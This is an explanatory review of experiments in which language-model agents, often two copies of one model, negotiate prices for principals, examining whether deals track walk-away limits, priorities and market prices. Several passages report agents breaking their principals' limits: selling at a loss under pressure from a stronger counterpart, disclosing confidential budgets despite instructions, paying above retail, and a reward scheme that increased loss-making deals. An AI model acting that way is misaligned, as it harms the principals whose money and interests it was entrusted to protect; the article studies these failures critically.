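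A better approach is to report the agreement rate for every setting and count a failed talk as a gain of zero for both sides. Bergemann and colleagues give average gains with and without the failed talks. Opening offers and concessions are also useful because they exist even when a talk fails. For example, the sellers' copies conceded more in the Korean talks than in the English ones, and that comparison covers every usable run.

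### One number can change several things

When an experimenter changes a limit in a prompt, the model may infer that other things have changed too. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found this problem when they used GPT-4o-mini to simulate shoppers, with 40 products priced from zero to twice the normal level. When the prompt gave a higher price, the model also assumed that the shopper had paid more last time and that a competing product cost more. Its willingness to buy first rose with the price and then fell, whereas about 1,000 human participants bought less as prices went up.

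A minimum of $140 could likewise suggest a better bicycle than a minimum of $100. If the seller's copy then praises the bicycle, the price might rise because both agents think it is worth more, not because the seller's copy holds out for its principal. Stating a fixed market price prevents this, but it could also draw the agents' attention to a number they would otherwise have ignored. Gui and Toubia warn of this side effect and get better results by telling the model how the experiment varies the price. In a negotiation, that would mean telling the agents that the limit was drawn at random. Agents working for real principals will never read such a sentence, so it is worth running the test with and without it.

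List prices can also reveal the other side's limit. For items from the classified-ads site Craigslist, Bergemann and colleagues take half the posted price as the historical low, which puts every seller's limit between 30% and 45% of the posted price. A model trained on many such negotiations could learn this range and hardly need to bargain. Personas can also hint at a limit. For example, a student who is moving out tomorrow presumably has a low minimum. Assigning personas at random, as Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) do in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, makes the results noisier but doesn't favour any particular limit.

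### Unstable shares and misleading percentages

Surplus shares swing widely when there is little to divide. If habit or rounding adds $5 to the price, the seller's share rises by 5 percentage points when the surplus is $100, but by 50 points when it is $10. Takenami and colleagues had this problem with a stool for which the seller's target was $15 and the buyer's was $13. On their scale, where 1 means the seller reached the target in full, one extra dollar adds about 0.7 to the seller's score. They worked out the limits for this scale afterwards and never gave them to the agents, so their scores can be used to measure the effect of an opening anchor but not of a limit.

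Deng and colleagues held the seller's cost at $1,000 and raised the buyer's value from $1,000 to $2,900. The seller's share of the surplus stabilized only once the value reached about $2,000, and they estimated the agents' patience from only the upper half of the range. Fitting the regression to prices in dollars avoids dividing by a tiny surplus and having to choose which half of the data to trust.

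Percentages of explained variance are easy to misread for a different reason. The variance that a factor explains grows with the squares of both its slope and the range over which the experimenter varied it. In the invented model, the market price has three times the slope of the buyer's limit, but the two explain the same amount of variance if the buyer's limit varies over a range three times as wide.

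Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in buyers' shares to patience, but their four factors together explain only 15% of the total variation. They also compared discount factors as far apart as 0.4 and 0.9. If they had used 0.8 and 0.9 with the same models, patience would probably have looked much less important. The seller's production cost was always $30 per unit, so the 90% doesn't show whether patience matters more than a seller's limit. Slopes are easier to compare across experiments because they don't automatically grow when someone chooses a wider range of values.

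### Replacing one of the copies

When two copies of a model settle near a default price, the price alone doesn't show whether the buyer's copy, the seller's copy or both ignored their limits. Replacing one copy with a different model can help show this, because it tests whether deals still settle near that price without a second copy. Similarly, pairing every buyer's prompt with every seller's prompt separates the effects of the two prompt authors.

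A scripted counterpart gives even more control. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called TERMS-Bench that uses one. The counterpart is a program with a hidden limit, level of urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). In each round it may accept the offer it has received. If it makes another offer, it moves some fraction of the way from its last offer towards its limit, with a little random noise. A language model only puts these moves into words.

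Every agent faces the same 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller, and makes the first offer in half of its negotiations in each role. In a third of the negotiations, no deal is possible within both sides' limits. Another third vary the counterpart's urgency but draw the limits in the usual way. Because the program and the draws are the same for everyone, differences in results come from the agents. One of the simple formulas used as baselines always concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit. It gets 39% of the available surplus, compared with 19% for GPT-4o-mini and 69% for Claude Opus 4.6.

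The design can also show why an agent fails. Zhang and colleagues reran negotiations after telling the agent the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance. GPT-4o-mini barely improved, so its main problem was using such information rather than inferring it. This is harder to show in ordinary negotiations between two models, because nobody knows exactly how the other model would respond to a better strategy.

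But the script's offers move towards its own limit, so even an agent that accepts the first permissible offer will tend to get prices that follow that limit. A positive slope between the price and the counterpart's limit therefore can't be credited to the model. The agent's own limit is more informative, because the script has no access to it. If the price moves with the agent's limit while the counterpart's stays fixed, the agent's behaviour must be the reason. The test's main scores are surplus shares, which don't measure how much the price moves with the agent's limit, but this could be estimated because the test varies the limits.

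TERMS-Bench cannot isolate the effect of a market price either. One version adds real products and reference prices from Amazon, but it also makes the zone of agreement about ten times narrower relative to the range of possible prices, so either difference could explain a change in the results. The benchmark also doesn't show how an agent behaves towards a copy of itself, because a model makes the decisions for only one side. Testing that requires running the same agent with the same limits against both the script and its own copy. If the agent's price follows its principal's limit against the script but not against the copy, the agent is able to use the limit, and the pairing removed the limit's effect on the price.

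## Do agreed prices follow the two walk-away prices?

In 2024, Deng and colleagues varied both limits more systematically than the later studies below. They had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which is now long out of date, negotiate as buyer and seller. Each copy's limit ranged from $1,000 to $1,900 in steps of $100, and neither was given the other's limit. The copies negotiated ten times at each of the 100 combinations.

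The buyer's limit was above the seller's in 45 combinations, and the copies closed a deal in 91.8% of those talks. Average prices changed smoothly across the grid, from the corner where both limits were low to the one where both were high. The average deviation from the equal-split price was about 8.7% of the surplus.

Part of this pattern would appear if the copies had a default price of $1,450, the middle of the grid, and settled there whenever both limits allowed it and otherwise at the limit that ruled it out.

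| Seller's limit | Buyer's limit | Equal split | Default of $1,450, cut off at the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,100 | $1,050 | $1,100 |
| $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,250 | $1,450 |
| $1,000 | $1,900 | $1,450 | $1,450 |
| $1,400 | $1,900 | $1,650 | $1,450 |
| $1,800 | $1,900 | $1,850 | $1,800 |

Under both rules, prices are low when both limits are low and high when both are high. But in the 25 combinations where the seller's limit is at most $1,400 and the buyer's is at least $1,500, an even split gives prices from $1,250 to $1,650, while the default always gives $1,450. Under the default, a map of average prices would therefore have a flat block covering more than half of the profitable combinations. Deng and colleagues instead describe a smooth transition, which is consistent with a steadily rising midpoint, so a pure default is unlikely. However, they didn't estimate the response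 slopes, and slopes of 0.3 and 0.5 would both look smooth on a map.

The 8.7% is less informative than the map because the paper defines the measure with a sign but describes the result as if it had none. If 8.7% is the average size of the deviations, regardless of direction, it rules out the $1,450 default, which would be off by 32% of the surplus on average. But if deviations above and below the midpoint cancel, that default would average zero, and a default of about $1,510 would average close to 8.7%.

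Averages can also hide how erratic individual deals are. In two of the published talks, the seller's limit was $1,000 and the buyer's was $1,100. One ended at $1,100, giving the seller the whole surplus, and the other ended at $1,000, giving it all to the buyer. The average of the two prices is $1,050, the same as an equal split.

A more serious limitation is that neither copy had anything to base a default price on. The product was just "an item", with no description or market price, so the only dollar figure each copy started with was its own limit. The required output format also drew attention to that limit, because each copy had to write down the latest offer and its own limit and compare them before every message. People who ask a model to sell a bicycle for them probably won't request this comparison, and the model is likely to have some idea of what bicycles cost.

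### Two tests with less to go on

Deng and colleagues kept the seller's limit at $1,000 and raised the buyer's to as much as $2,900, which allows a rough estimate of how much the price rises with the buyer's limit. Both copies knew both limits, and when the instructions asked for patience, the seller's share of the gap between the limits averaged about 63% over the upper half of that range. If the share was the same throughout the upper half, the price rose by 63 cents for each extra dollar of the buyer's limit, from $1,630 to about $2,200. If the price had stayed at $1,630, the seller's share would have fallen to 33% at the top of the range. However, the instructions also described the other side's limit as, in a sense, the agent's target price, so some of this response came from the prompt.

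The house sale that Shah and colleagues studied also had a basic version, in which both sides saw an asking price of $240,000 and recent sales of similar homes. In an earlier study, human pairs with the same limits (a seller's minimum of $225,000 and a buyer's maximum of $235,000) settled at a median of $230,000, exactly halfway. Each of the four models then negotiated with itself 100 times. Two had a median of $225,000, and the others $226,300 and $228,500. The copies acting for buyers typically anchored at $225,000, though they didn't know that this was the seller's minimum. Because the limits were fixed, these medians can't show how much prices move when the limits change, but they show that two copies of a model don't automatically split the surplus evenly.

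### Groceries with random limits

In 2026, Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in negotiations over ten cheap grocery items. Copies of each model played Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-offer game, sending a message with each offer. The game ended when the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, or after six rounds.

The experimenters drew new limits for every negotiation, the seller's from the lower half of the item's price range and the buyer's from the upper half. They also varied what the copies knew. Each model negotiated with itself 80 times in each of four conditions, and at least 97.5% of the negotiations in every condition ended in a deal. The table gives the average deviation from the equal-split price as a fraction of the surplus. A positive number means the price favoured the seller.

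| Model | Both know both limits | Each knows only its own | Only the seller knows both | Only the buyer knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.21 | +0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.21 | +0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.04 | +0.01 | −0.17 | +0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.00 | +0.06 | −0.09 | +0.17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.07 | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.15 |

With private limits, the averages are between −0.03 and +0.10, which is close to an even split. But a fixed price in the middle of each item's range would average zero, because its deviations from an even split would cancel out. In a typical negotiation, that price would still miss an even split by about 19% of the surplus. Averaging the size of the misses, regardless of direction, would have distinguished a fixed price from an even split.

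The middle of the range is also a sensible price to settle on. When the limits are private, the prompt gives each copy the range that the other's limit comes from, so each knows that the other can accept the middle price. Neither has much reason to agree to a worse price, whatever its own limit is.

Individual negotiations could show whether prices follow the limits within the range. Miceli-Barone and colleagues print five from the untrained models:

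| Item and model | Seller's limit | Buyer's limit | Equal split | Middle of range | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread, Claude Opus 4.7 | $1.32 | $2.64 | $1.98 | $2.35 | $2.30 |
| Bananas, GPT-5.2 | $1.20 | $2.00 | $1.60 | $1.60 | $1.55 |
| Salt, GPT-5.2 | $0.88 | $1.45 | $1.17 | $1.20 | $1.08 |
| Rice, Qwen3.5-9B | $2.08 | $2.58 | $2.33 | $2.10 | $2.44 |
| Water, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.03 | $4.88 | $3.96 | $3.88 | $4.10 |

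The bread deal looks like a default, with a price 5 cents from the middle of the range and 32 cents from the equal split. In notes the buyer couldn't see, the seller's copy planned to settle between $2.30 and $2.50, about a dollar above its limit. The rice deal looks closer to an equal split, with a price about 11 cents from that split and 34 cents above the middle of the range. In the other three deals, the middle of the range and the equal split are too close together to tell which one the price follows. The buyers of rice and water also knew both limits, and the researchers chose all five talks to illustrate honesty and trust, so they are not a random sample.

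The last two columns of the larger table are better evidence that the models weren't just returning the middle of the range. If they were, the average deviation would be zero in every condition. But telling only one copy about the other's limit moved the average price by up to a fifth of the surplus, although in an unexpected direction.

### Knowing the other side's limit made the deal worse

When one side's copy knew the other side's limit and they reached a deal, the side that knew less got most of the surplus, for all five models and in both roles. A seller's copy that knew the buyer's limit got between 29% and 42% of the surplus, and a buyer's copy that knew the seller's limit got between 32% and 37%. These shares are lower than expected, since a seller who knows the most that the buyer will pay ought to get a price close to it.

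Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which the uninformed copy opens with an extreme offer and the informed copy concedes towards it. The same effect would arise if each copy opened at the most favourable price it thought the other might accept, and the two then met halfway. For example, rice has a range of $1.20 to $3.00. If the limits are $1.65 and $2.55, a seller that knows the buyer's limit opens at $2.55, while a buyer that knows only the range opens at $1.20. They meet at about $1.88, which is below the equal split of $2.10 by about 22 cents, or a quarter of the surplus. If both copies know the limits, or neither does, the same rule gives the equal split.

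In the printed talks, the informed copies asked for even less than this. The water buyer had been given the seller's minimum of $3.03 but opened at $3.50, which offered the seller a quarter of the surplus. The seller, which hadn't been given the buyer's maximum of $4.88, opened at $4.75. They settled at $4.10, which left the buyer with 42% of the surplus. The rice buyer offered 44% of the surplus in its first offer and finished with 29%.

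Deng and colleagues made a similar comparison and got the opposite result. Their copies were told to close quickly, and the seller's limit was again $1,000. When the buyer's limit was $2,000 or more, the seller averaged 78% of the surplus if both copies knew both limits, and about 50% if only the buyer did. The buyer knew the seller's limit in both cases, so the difference measures what the seller lost by not knowing the buyer's limit, although Deng and colleagues interpret it as the buyer exploiting its information. In the grocery negotiations, withholding the buyer's limit from the seller raised the seller's share by 17 to 22 percentage points.

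The two results may be compatible. Deng and colleagues print five talks, all with the patient instructions, and in each the seller has a limit of $1,000 and opens at $2,000. If the hurried sellers opened at a similar figure, they asked a buyer with a limit of $2,900 for much too little. A seller who knew that limit could have started near $2,900. The grocery sellers knew the range and could open near the top of it, often above what the buyer would pay. If this explanation is right, whether ignorance hurts or helps an agent depends on whether it guesses too low or too high. The studies also differ in the models, the order of offers and the instructions about speed, so testing the explanation would require using the same model with both kinds of range.

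Informed copies did not take full advantage of what they knew in either study. In the informed-buyer test, the buyer knew that the seller would accept $1,000 but still gave up about half of the surplus. With a buyer's limit of $2,900, an even split would be a price of $1,950. The buyer's own limit apparently raised the price, even though the seller did not know it.

### Cheap and expensive goods

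Bergemann and colleagues ran a much larger tournament. DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3 each bought from and sold to every model, including itself. All 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 listings, for 15,000 talks in total. A deal could benefit both sides in 400 of the listings. The agents made binding offers through a separate command, so a price mentioned in conversation didn't count as an offer.

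To see whether performance depended on what an item was worth, the researchers sorted the profitable listings into five tiers by the agent's own limit:

- As a buyer, o3 got 44% to 50% of the surplus in every tier, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 42% to 48%.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash got 17% as a buyer in the lowest tier and 30% in the highest.
- DeepSeek-V3's share as a seller fell from 55% in the lowest tier to 45% in the highest.

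Bergemann and colleagues conclude that stronger models scale their bargaining to an item's value, while weaker ones do well only when a wide zone of agreement makes up for their mistakes. Stable shares show that prices scale with an item's value, but not that they follow the limits, because limits and market prices rise together across the catalogue.

If an item has a historical low of $100, a seller's limit of $75 and a buyer's limit of $165, a price set at 1.2 times the historical low is $120, which happens to split the surplus evenly. For an item ten times as expensive, with limits of $750 and $1,650, the same rule gives $1,200 and another even split. A model could therefore ignore both limits and still produce constant shares of the surplus.

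The unstable shares may be more informative. Some buyers are in the top tier because their limit is high for that item. If the buyer's limit in the example rises from $165 to $195 and the price stays at $120, the buyer's share rises from 50% to about 63%. If the seller's limit rises from $75 to $90 instead, the seller's share drops to 40%. The shares for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 change in the directions that an unchanged price would produce. But rational bargainers with private limits also let the price move by less than half of a change in either limit, and the wider zones of agreement could affect the shares too. The tiers also combine all five opponents, so they can't show what happens when a model negotiates against itself.

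Splits are available for two same-model pairings. The seller got 51.5% of the surplus when DeepSeek-V3 played both sides and 67.7% when o3 did. The items, limits and rules were the same, so the 16-point difference comes from the model, not the principals. Across all opponents, o3's sellers opened at about three times their limit, compared with roughly twice for the other four models. The rules had sellers go first, which probably helped them more when they opened that high.

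If o3's split were the same for every pair of limits, the price would rise by 68 cents for each extra dollar in the buyer's limit and 32 cents for each extra dollar in the seller's. An average over hundreds of listings can't confirm this, because prices tied to the market could produce the same average share.

### Why did buyers with more money get smaller discounts?

Zhu and colleagues varied one limit more directly in their consumer negotiations. They gave each buyer's agent one of five budgets for the same product and told it to get the lowest possible price. The average discount from the retail price fell as the budget rose, and the gap between the largest and smallest discounts was nearly 9 percentage points.

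Budget limits alone may explain part of this gap. One product, a Toyota Camry, has a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale price of $21,596. A buyer whose budget equals the wholesale price needs a discount of at least 20%, a buyer with a budget halfway between wholesale and retail needs at least 10%, and a buyer with the full retail price needs no discount. Average discounts would therefore tend to fall as budgets rose, even if the agents used the budget only as a ceiling.

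The two highest budgets don't have this problem, since both cover any price up to retail. Zhu and colleagues report that buyer agents with budgets at or above retail tended to accept a seller's price as soon as they could afford it, instead of pressing for a lower one.

This can happen without any leak. Suppose the seller's agent starts at $26,995 and lowers its price by $500 a round, and the buyer's agent accepts the first price within its budget. The buyer's agent pays $25,995 if its budget is $26,000, and $23,995 if its budget is $24,000. The price falls by the same $2,000 as the budget, even though the buyer's agent never revealed its limit or bargained.

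In other talks, many buyers' agents readily disclosed their budget when the seller asked early on, despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary. The sellers then aimed for that figure, even when it was above the retail price, and some buyers accepted. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never paid more than retail, but the other models sometimes did when the budget was high. The buyer's agent could see the retail price too, so a high budget didn't justify paying more than that.

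A higher limit can justify a higher price if the car is worth more to that buyer, but a budget is only what the buyer can spend. The agents had only the budget figure, and the results are averaged over all the models and pairings, so the results can't show how much of the effect came from a mistaken belief that a richer principal wants the car more. An experimenter could measure this by telling the agent both what the car is worth to its principal and what the principal can spend, then varying each separately. The price should change with the car's worth to the principal but not with the budget, unless the budget prevents a deal.

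Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested how much a buyer's agent reveals about its limit without naming it. They had agents shop for wireless headphones, then had a second language model read each conversation and guess the most the buyer would pay. In one condition, each agent had one of six confidential budgets between $50 and $500 and strict instructions not to disclose it. In the other, the agent had no number, only a description of the customer, such as a consultant who travels often and wants reliable noise cancellation. The researchers wrote each description to suggest one of the same six spending levels.

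The guess rose by about 21 cents for each extra dollar when the agent had a confidential budget, and by a full dollar when it had a description of the customer instead. Removing occupations, lifestyle details and financial vocabulary from the conversations lowered the second figure only to 93 cents, because the agents' questions and judgments about products still reflected the customer they were shopping for. Alavi and Nozari argue that a confidentiality instruction can't prevent this, since the agent has no particular number to withhold and is shopping as the description suggests.

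These figures measure how well a reader can guess the limit, not how far the price moves. Still, a seller's agent that guessed equally well could charge the consultant more, even though nobody had mentioned a budget. The price would then closely follow the buyer's walk-away price, at the buyer's expense.

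## Do the agents walk away when the limits rule out a deal?

When the most a buyer will pay is less than the least a seller will accept, the right outcome is no deal. If a bicycle's buyer will pay at most $200 and the seller's minimum rises from $190 to $210, the agents should go from making a deal to walking away. This is true however patient the two sides are, and whether their limits reflect what the bicycle is worth to them or offers they have elsewhere. A researcher who knows both limits can also judge each negotiation separately, without averaging over reruns. Prices are harder to judge when a deal is possible, because a price that barely moves when a limit changes can be a fault or a sensible response, depending on what the agents believe about the market and each other.

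Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. Two copies that settle on $150 unless a limit forbids it would walk away correctly every time, so a perfect record shows that the limits can block a deal, not that they influence the price. A deal also fails if only one copy refuses. If the price on offer is $195, only the seller's copy has a reason to say no, but the buyer's copy also gets credit for walking away, even though it did nothing.

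### Deals in an empty zone

In Deng and colleagues' 2024 grid with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the seller's limit was above the buyer's in 45 of the 100 combinations. The model's copies still closed about 5% of those talks, mostly when the two limits were close. In the worst combination, with a buyer's limit of $1,800 and a seller's limit of $1,900, they made four deals, though in only ten talks. They closed no more than 30% of talks in any of the other 44.

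Deng and colleagues got the 5% figure after they had already changed the prompt to address the problem. With earlier prompts, the agents tended to compromise on their limit and sometimes treated it as a target. The final prompt repeats that the limit is absolute, that getting close to it is not enough and that it is not a target. Someone who only typed in a minimum price would presumably have seen more of these deals from that model.

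Bergemann and colleagues' tournament included 200 listings where the two sides' limits ruled out a deal. Their prompt is also strict, prohibiting loss-making deals and telling the agent to recall its limit and calculate its gain before deciding. The table shows how often each model accepted a loss for its own principal, averaged over all five opponents, including itself.

| Model | Buyer, deal possible | Seller, deal possible | Buyer, empty zone | Seller, empty zone |
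|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.45% | 0.70% | 0.10% | 0.60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.40% | 1.90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.25% | 0.10% | 0.20% | 2.30% |
| o3 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.00% |

Most of the sellers' failures in empty zones involved one buyer, o3. In empty-zone talks with o3, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 3.5% and DeepSeek-V3 0.5%. GPT-4.1 and the two Gemini models never sold at a loss in an empty zone to any other buyer, including their own copies, so their seller rates in the table come entirely from talks with o3.

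The same arithmetic covers each model's 200 talks with its own copy where the limits ruled out a deal. Both Gemini models and o3 closed none of these, GPT-4.1 closed at most one, and DeepSeek-V3 closed four, or 2%. DeepSeek-V3's sellers made only two such deals in 800 talks with the other models, so the model may have been more likely to make them when facing its own copy, but six deals are too few to be confident.

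### Budgets, costs and endless talks

Zhu and colleagues tested the limits with much less prompting. They simply told each agent to reject deals beyond its limit, and their lowest budget was below the wholesale price, so it ruled out a deal. These are the overall rates at which each model broke its own limit:

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below wholesale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
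| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

No buyer went over budget when the budget was at or above the retail price. Most sellers did worst when the buyer had the lowest budget, and Qwen2.5-7B then sold below wholesale almost 18.5% of the time. Even o4-mini sometimes sold below wholesale at that budget, though it never did at any other.

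The figures for o3 are much higher than in the tournament, where it almost never broke its own limit. The stricter prompt probably explains part of the difference, and measurement error may explain some of the rest. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o read each conversation to find the price and decide whether the buyer had accepted, and a misread price could look like a broken limit. The tournament didn't need this step because its agents made offers through separate commands.

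Agents can also avoid a bad deal without walking away. Zhu and colleagues found that some talks ran to the 30-round maximum because neither side accepted or left. Often the buyer's agent kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum. This was most common when weaker models, especially Qwen2.5-7B, acted as buyers with low budgets. The principal loses no money on the item, but the agent has failed to recognize that there was nothing left to negotiate.

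Researchers need to record who ended each negotiation, because a count of failed deals doesn't show which agent decided to leave. The scripted counterpart in *TERMS-Bench* can leave from the halfway point of the talks, but only if the agent's current offer is beyond the counterpart's limit. The further the offer is beyond that limit, the likelier the counterpart is to leave. If the offer misses the limit by 0.1 on the benchmark's normalized scale, the formula gives a chance of about 18% per round at the halfway point and 50% at the last round. An agent that never gives up would therefore often end without a deal.

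### Losses when a good deal was available

In the supply-contract study by Liang and Xu, a profitable contract always existed, so the agents never needed to end a negotiation without a deal, only to reject contracts that lost money. The three flagship models never accepted a loss when negotiating with their own copies. The mid-tier models accepted one in 0.6% of deals, all involving Qwen3-32B, and the baseline models in 19.2%.

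Two of the three baseline models made nearly all of the deals in which one side lost money. This happened in 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's deals and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's, compared with 2.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B were the only models in the study that don't reason, meaning that they don't work through a problem at length before answering. They were also the oldest, so Liang and Xu don't claim that the lack of reasoning caused the difference.

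### Arithmetic, memory or a pull towards agreement?

An agent could accept a loss because it miscalculates, because it has lost track of its limit, or because it puts reaching a deal ahead of the limit. Liang and Xu point out that the result is the same for the principal. But the remedies differ, and the studies provide some evidence about which cause is responsible.

Faulty arithmetic best explains the losing deals in the supply contracts. Buyers had to calculate expected revenue from uncertain demand, while sellers only had to multiply the quantity by a cost of $30. Buyers accepted losses in 5.1% of deals and sellers in 1.4%. In one case, the copy of the model negotiating for the buyer proposed paying $2,400 for 40 units that the buyer could resell for $60 each, reasoning privately that this left a small profit. Selling all 40 units would only have covered the payment. Because demand might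 fall short, the expected revenue was about $2,161, which meant an expected loss of $239.

Liang and Xu describe 79% of the loss-making deals as revenue miscalculations and the rest as cost miscalculations. These labels seem to reflect which side lost money, so the percentages don't show that every case was a miscalculation. A comparison between studies is better evidence that miscalculation was the problem. GPT-4o-mini lost money as a buyer in 33.9% of its supply contracts, but went over budget in only 0.36% of cases in Zhu and colleagues' study, where it only had to compare a price with a budget. If it were simply too eager to agree, it should have done badly in both.

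Arithmetic is a weaker explanation for the tournament's results, because GPT-4.1's sellers had the same limits and the same comparison to make against every buyer, yet failed only against o3. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to pressure from a stronger negotiator, which seems plausible, since o3 conceded more slowly than any other buyer. Or o3 may have offered something besides money. Agents could attach a side offer to a price, but the scoring counted only the price, so a seller that accepted a low price plus an extra would be recorded as making a loss.

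In the clearest case of a pull towards agreement, from a talk that Deng and colleagues print, the buyer's copy of the model wrote down the seller's offer of $1,200 and its own limit of $1,100, then accepted because the offer was "close to my maximum acceptable price". In two other printed talks with the same offer and limit, the buyer's copy ended the conversation because the offer was too high, so the model could compare the two numbers.

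Training can strengthen this pull toward a deal. Bergemann and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B in two stages and measured how often it sold at a loss when the two sides' limits ruled out a deal. The rate fell from 4% to 0.5% or less after the model learned to imitate negotiations by DeepSeek-R1. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, it rose again to 4% against GPT-4.1 and 6.5% against o3-mini. Part of the reward was the agent's share of the surplus from a profitable deal. This part was zero whether the agent walked away or accepted a loss, so it rewarded profitable deals without penalizing bad ones. The larger Qwen3-14B stayed at 0.25% or below after the same training, so such a reward doesn't always have this effect.

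There is less evidence that agents fail because they forget their limits. Agents in Deng and colleagues' study had to restate their limit before every message, so forgetting is an unlikely cause of the remaining failures. Liang and Xu suggest that each extra round adds a chance of error, but their flagship models took the most rounds and made no loss-making deals. Forgetting is more plausible in Zhu and colleagues' study, where small models read their limit once and then negotiated for up to 30 rounds. An experimenter could test this by asking the agent for its limit right after it accepts a bad deal. If it gives the right number, it probably hadn't forgotten.

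Newer models have largely stopped accepting losses through bad arithmetic. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max accepted no losses in 720 supply negotiations with their own copies, and only three in 1,440 negotiations with one another, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. It is less clear that newer models resist pressure to accept a bad deal, because those negotiations always had a profitable solution, as did the grocery negotiations in which Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The tournament's results suggest that when no deal fits both sides' limits, the outcome depends partly on how much stronger the other side's agent is. A seller's agent that improves may still face a buyer's agent that has improved more, though not when both are copies of one model.

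### Missed deals in a narrow zone

An agent that rejected every offer would never make a loss-making deal, so an agent's record in empty zones should be judged together with the good deals it misses. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, o3 missed less than 1% of the tournament's profitable listings, DeepSeek-V3 3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 3.5%, GPT-4.1 5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 11%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which missed the most, also never closed a deal with itself in an empty zone, possibly because it was cautious.

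Agents seem to miss some profitable deals partly because the two sides' limits leave little room for agreement. When the buyer's limit was in the lowest two-fifths of the range, which usually leaves less room, copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a deal in about 84% of the talks where a profitable one was possible, compared with 92% when the limit was higher. Copies of o3 reached a deal in all such talks in the lowest two-fifths, so having little room doesn't have to prevent agreement.

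Deng and colleagues give two examples of missed deals. In both, the seller's minimum was $1,000 and the buyer's maximum was $1,100. The buyer's copy of the model offered $1,000 and then $1,050, the seller's copy held out for more, and the buyer left when the seller asked for $1,200. The seller's prompt instructed it to keep negotiating over an acceptable offer as long as it believed a higher price was possible, but didn't include the buyer's limit, which was only $50 above the last offer.

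Holding out sometimes gets a better price, so a missed deal isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose Deng and colleagues' copies had known that limits were spread evenly from $1,000 to $1,900, and each had made a single sealed offer. Under the strategies in Chatterjee and Samuelson's standard example, they would have reached a deal only if the surplus was at least $225, which rules out 17 of the 45 profitable combinations. The copies closed at least 70% of talks in every one of the 45, so by that standard they missed few deals. A principal might reasonably want an agent that risks losing a few more in return for better prices.

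## Do a principal's priorities show in deals with several terms?

When a deal has several terms, each principal can concede on the terms that matter less to them, so the same deal can suit both. In the two-issue example, bargaining theory predicted that reversing the buyer's priorities would move the buyer from getting all of one issue to getting none of it.

The closest test with copies of one model is the car sale that Cosentino and colleagues designed. Its ten terms are price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, car model, colour, interior, warranty, servicing and accessories. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, negotiated the sale 100 times in each of four conditions.

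### How the car sale scores a deal

Before each negotiation, a program randomly assigns each principal a weight for every term. Buyers always want a lower price and sellers a higher one, but how much they care about price varies. For a term with options, such as the car model, the program picks a favourite for each principal. A deal that includes the favourite raises that principal's score, and a deal with any other option lowers it.

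The score for a numerical term depends on where it falls in the range that side is allowed to accept. A buyer may pay $20,000 to $45,000 for a sedan, so a price of $35,000 is 60% of the way up the range and the buyer loses 60% of their weight on price. The researchers add up the scores for all the terms, then rescale the total so that 1 is the principal's ideal contract and 0 is the worst one within their ranges. They also treat that worst contract as the walk-away point, so almost any permitted deal beats no deal.

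In 123 sedan deals pooled from all four conditions, Cosentino and colleagues found that the final price followed the first price proposed much more closely than it followed either side's weight on price. They show this in scatter plots, without correlation coefficients, so it's hard to say how weak the link with the weights is.

### Should the price have followed its weight?

Bargaining theory predicts a fairly strong link between how much each side cares about price and the price they agree on, even though a buyer who cares a lot about price could be compensated through the other nine terms. Suppose two sides divide only a price range and one other term, and each side's weight on price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, with the rest on the other term. If every pair reached the Nash deal, the price would have a correlation of about −0.6 with the buyer's weight and +0.6 with the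 seller's. Adding more terms needn't change this much. With many terms to trade, the efficient deal usually gives the whole price range to the side that cares relatively more about price, and the correlations stay just below 0.6 in size. A link that strong should be easy to see in 123 deals.

A better defense of the models is that the prompts don't give them the weights. The prompts only sort the terms into critical, important and flexible, so two buyers whose weights on price fall in the same tier get the same instruction about it. Price is critical in every example that Cosentino and colleagues print. If that was typical, most agents had almost the same instruction about price, and no model could have made the price follow the weights closely.

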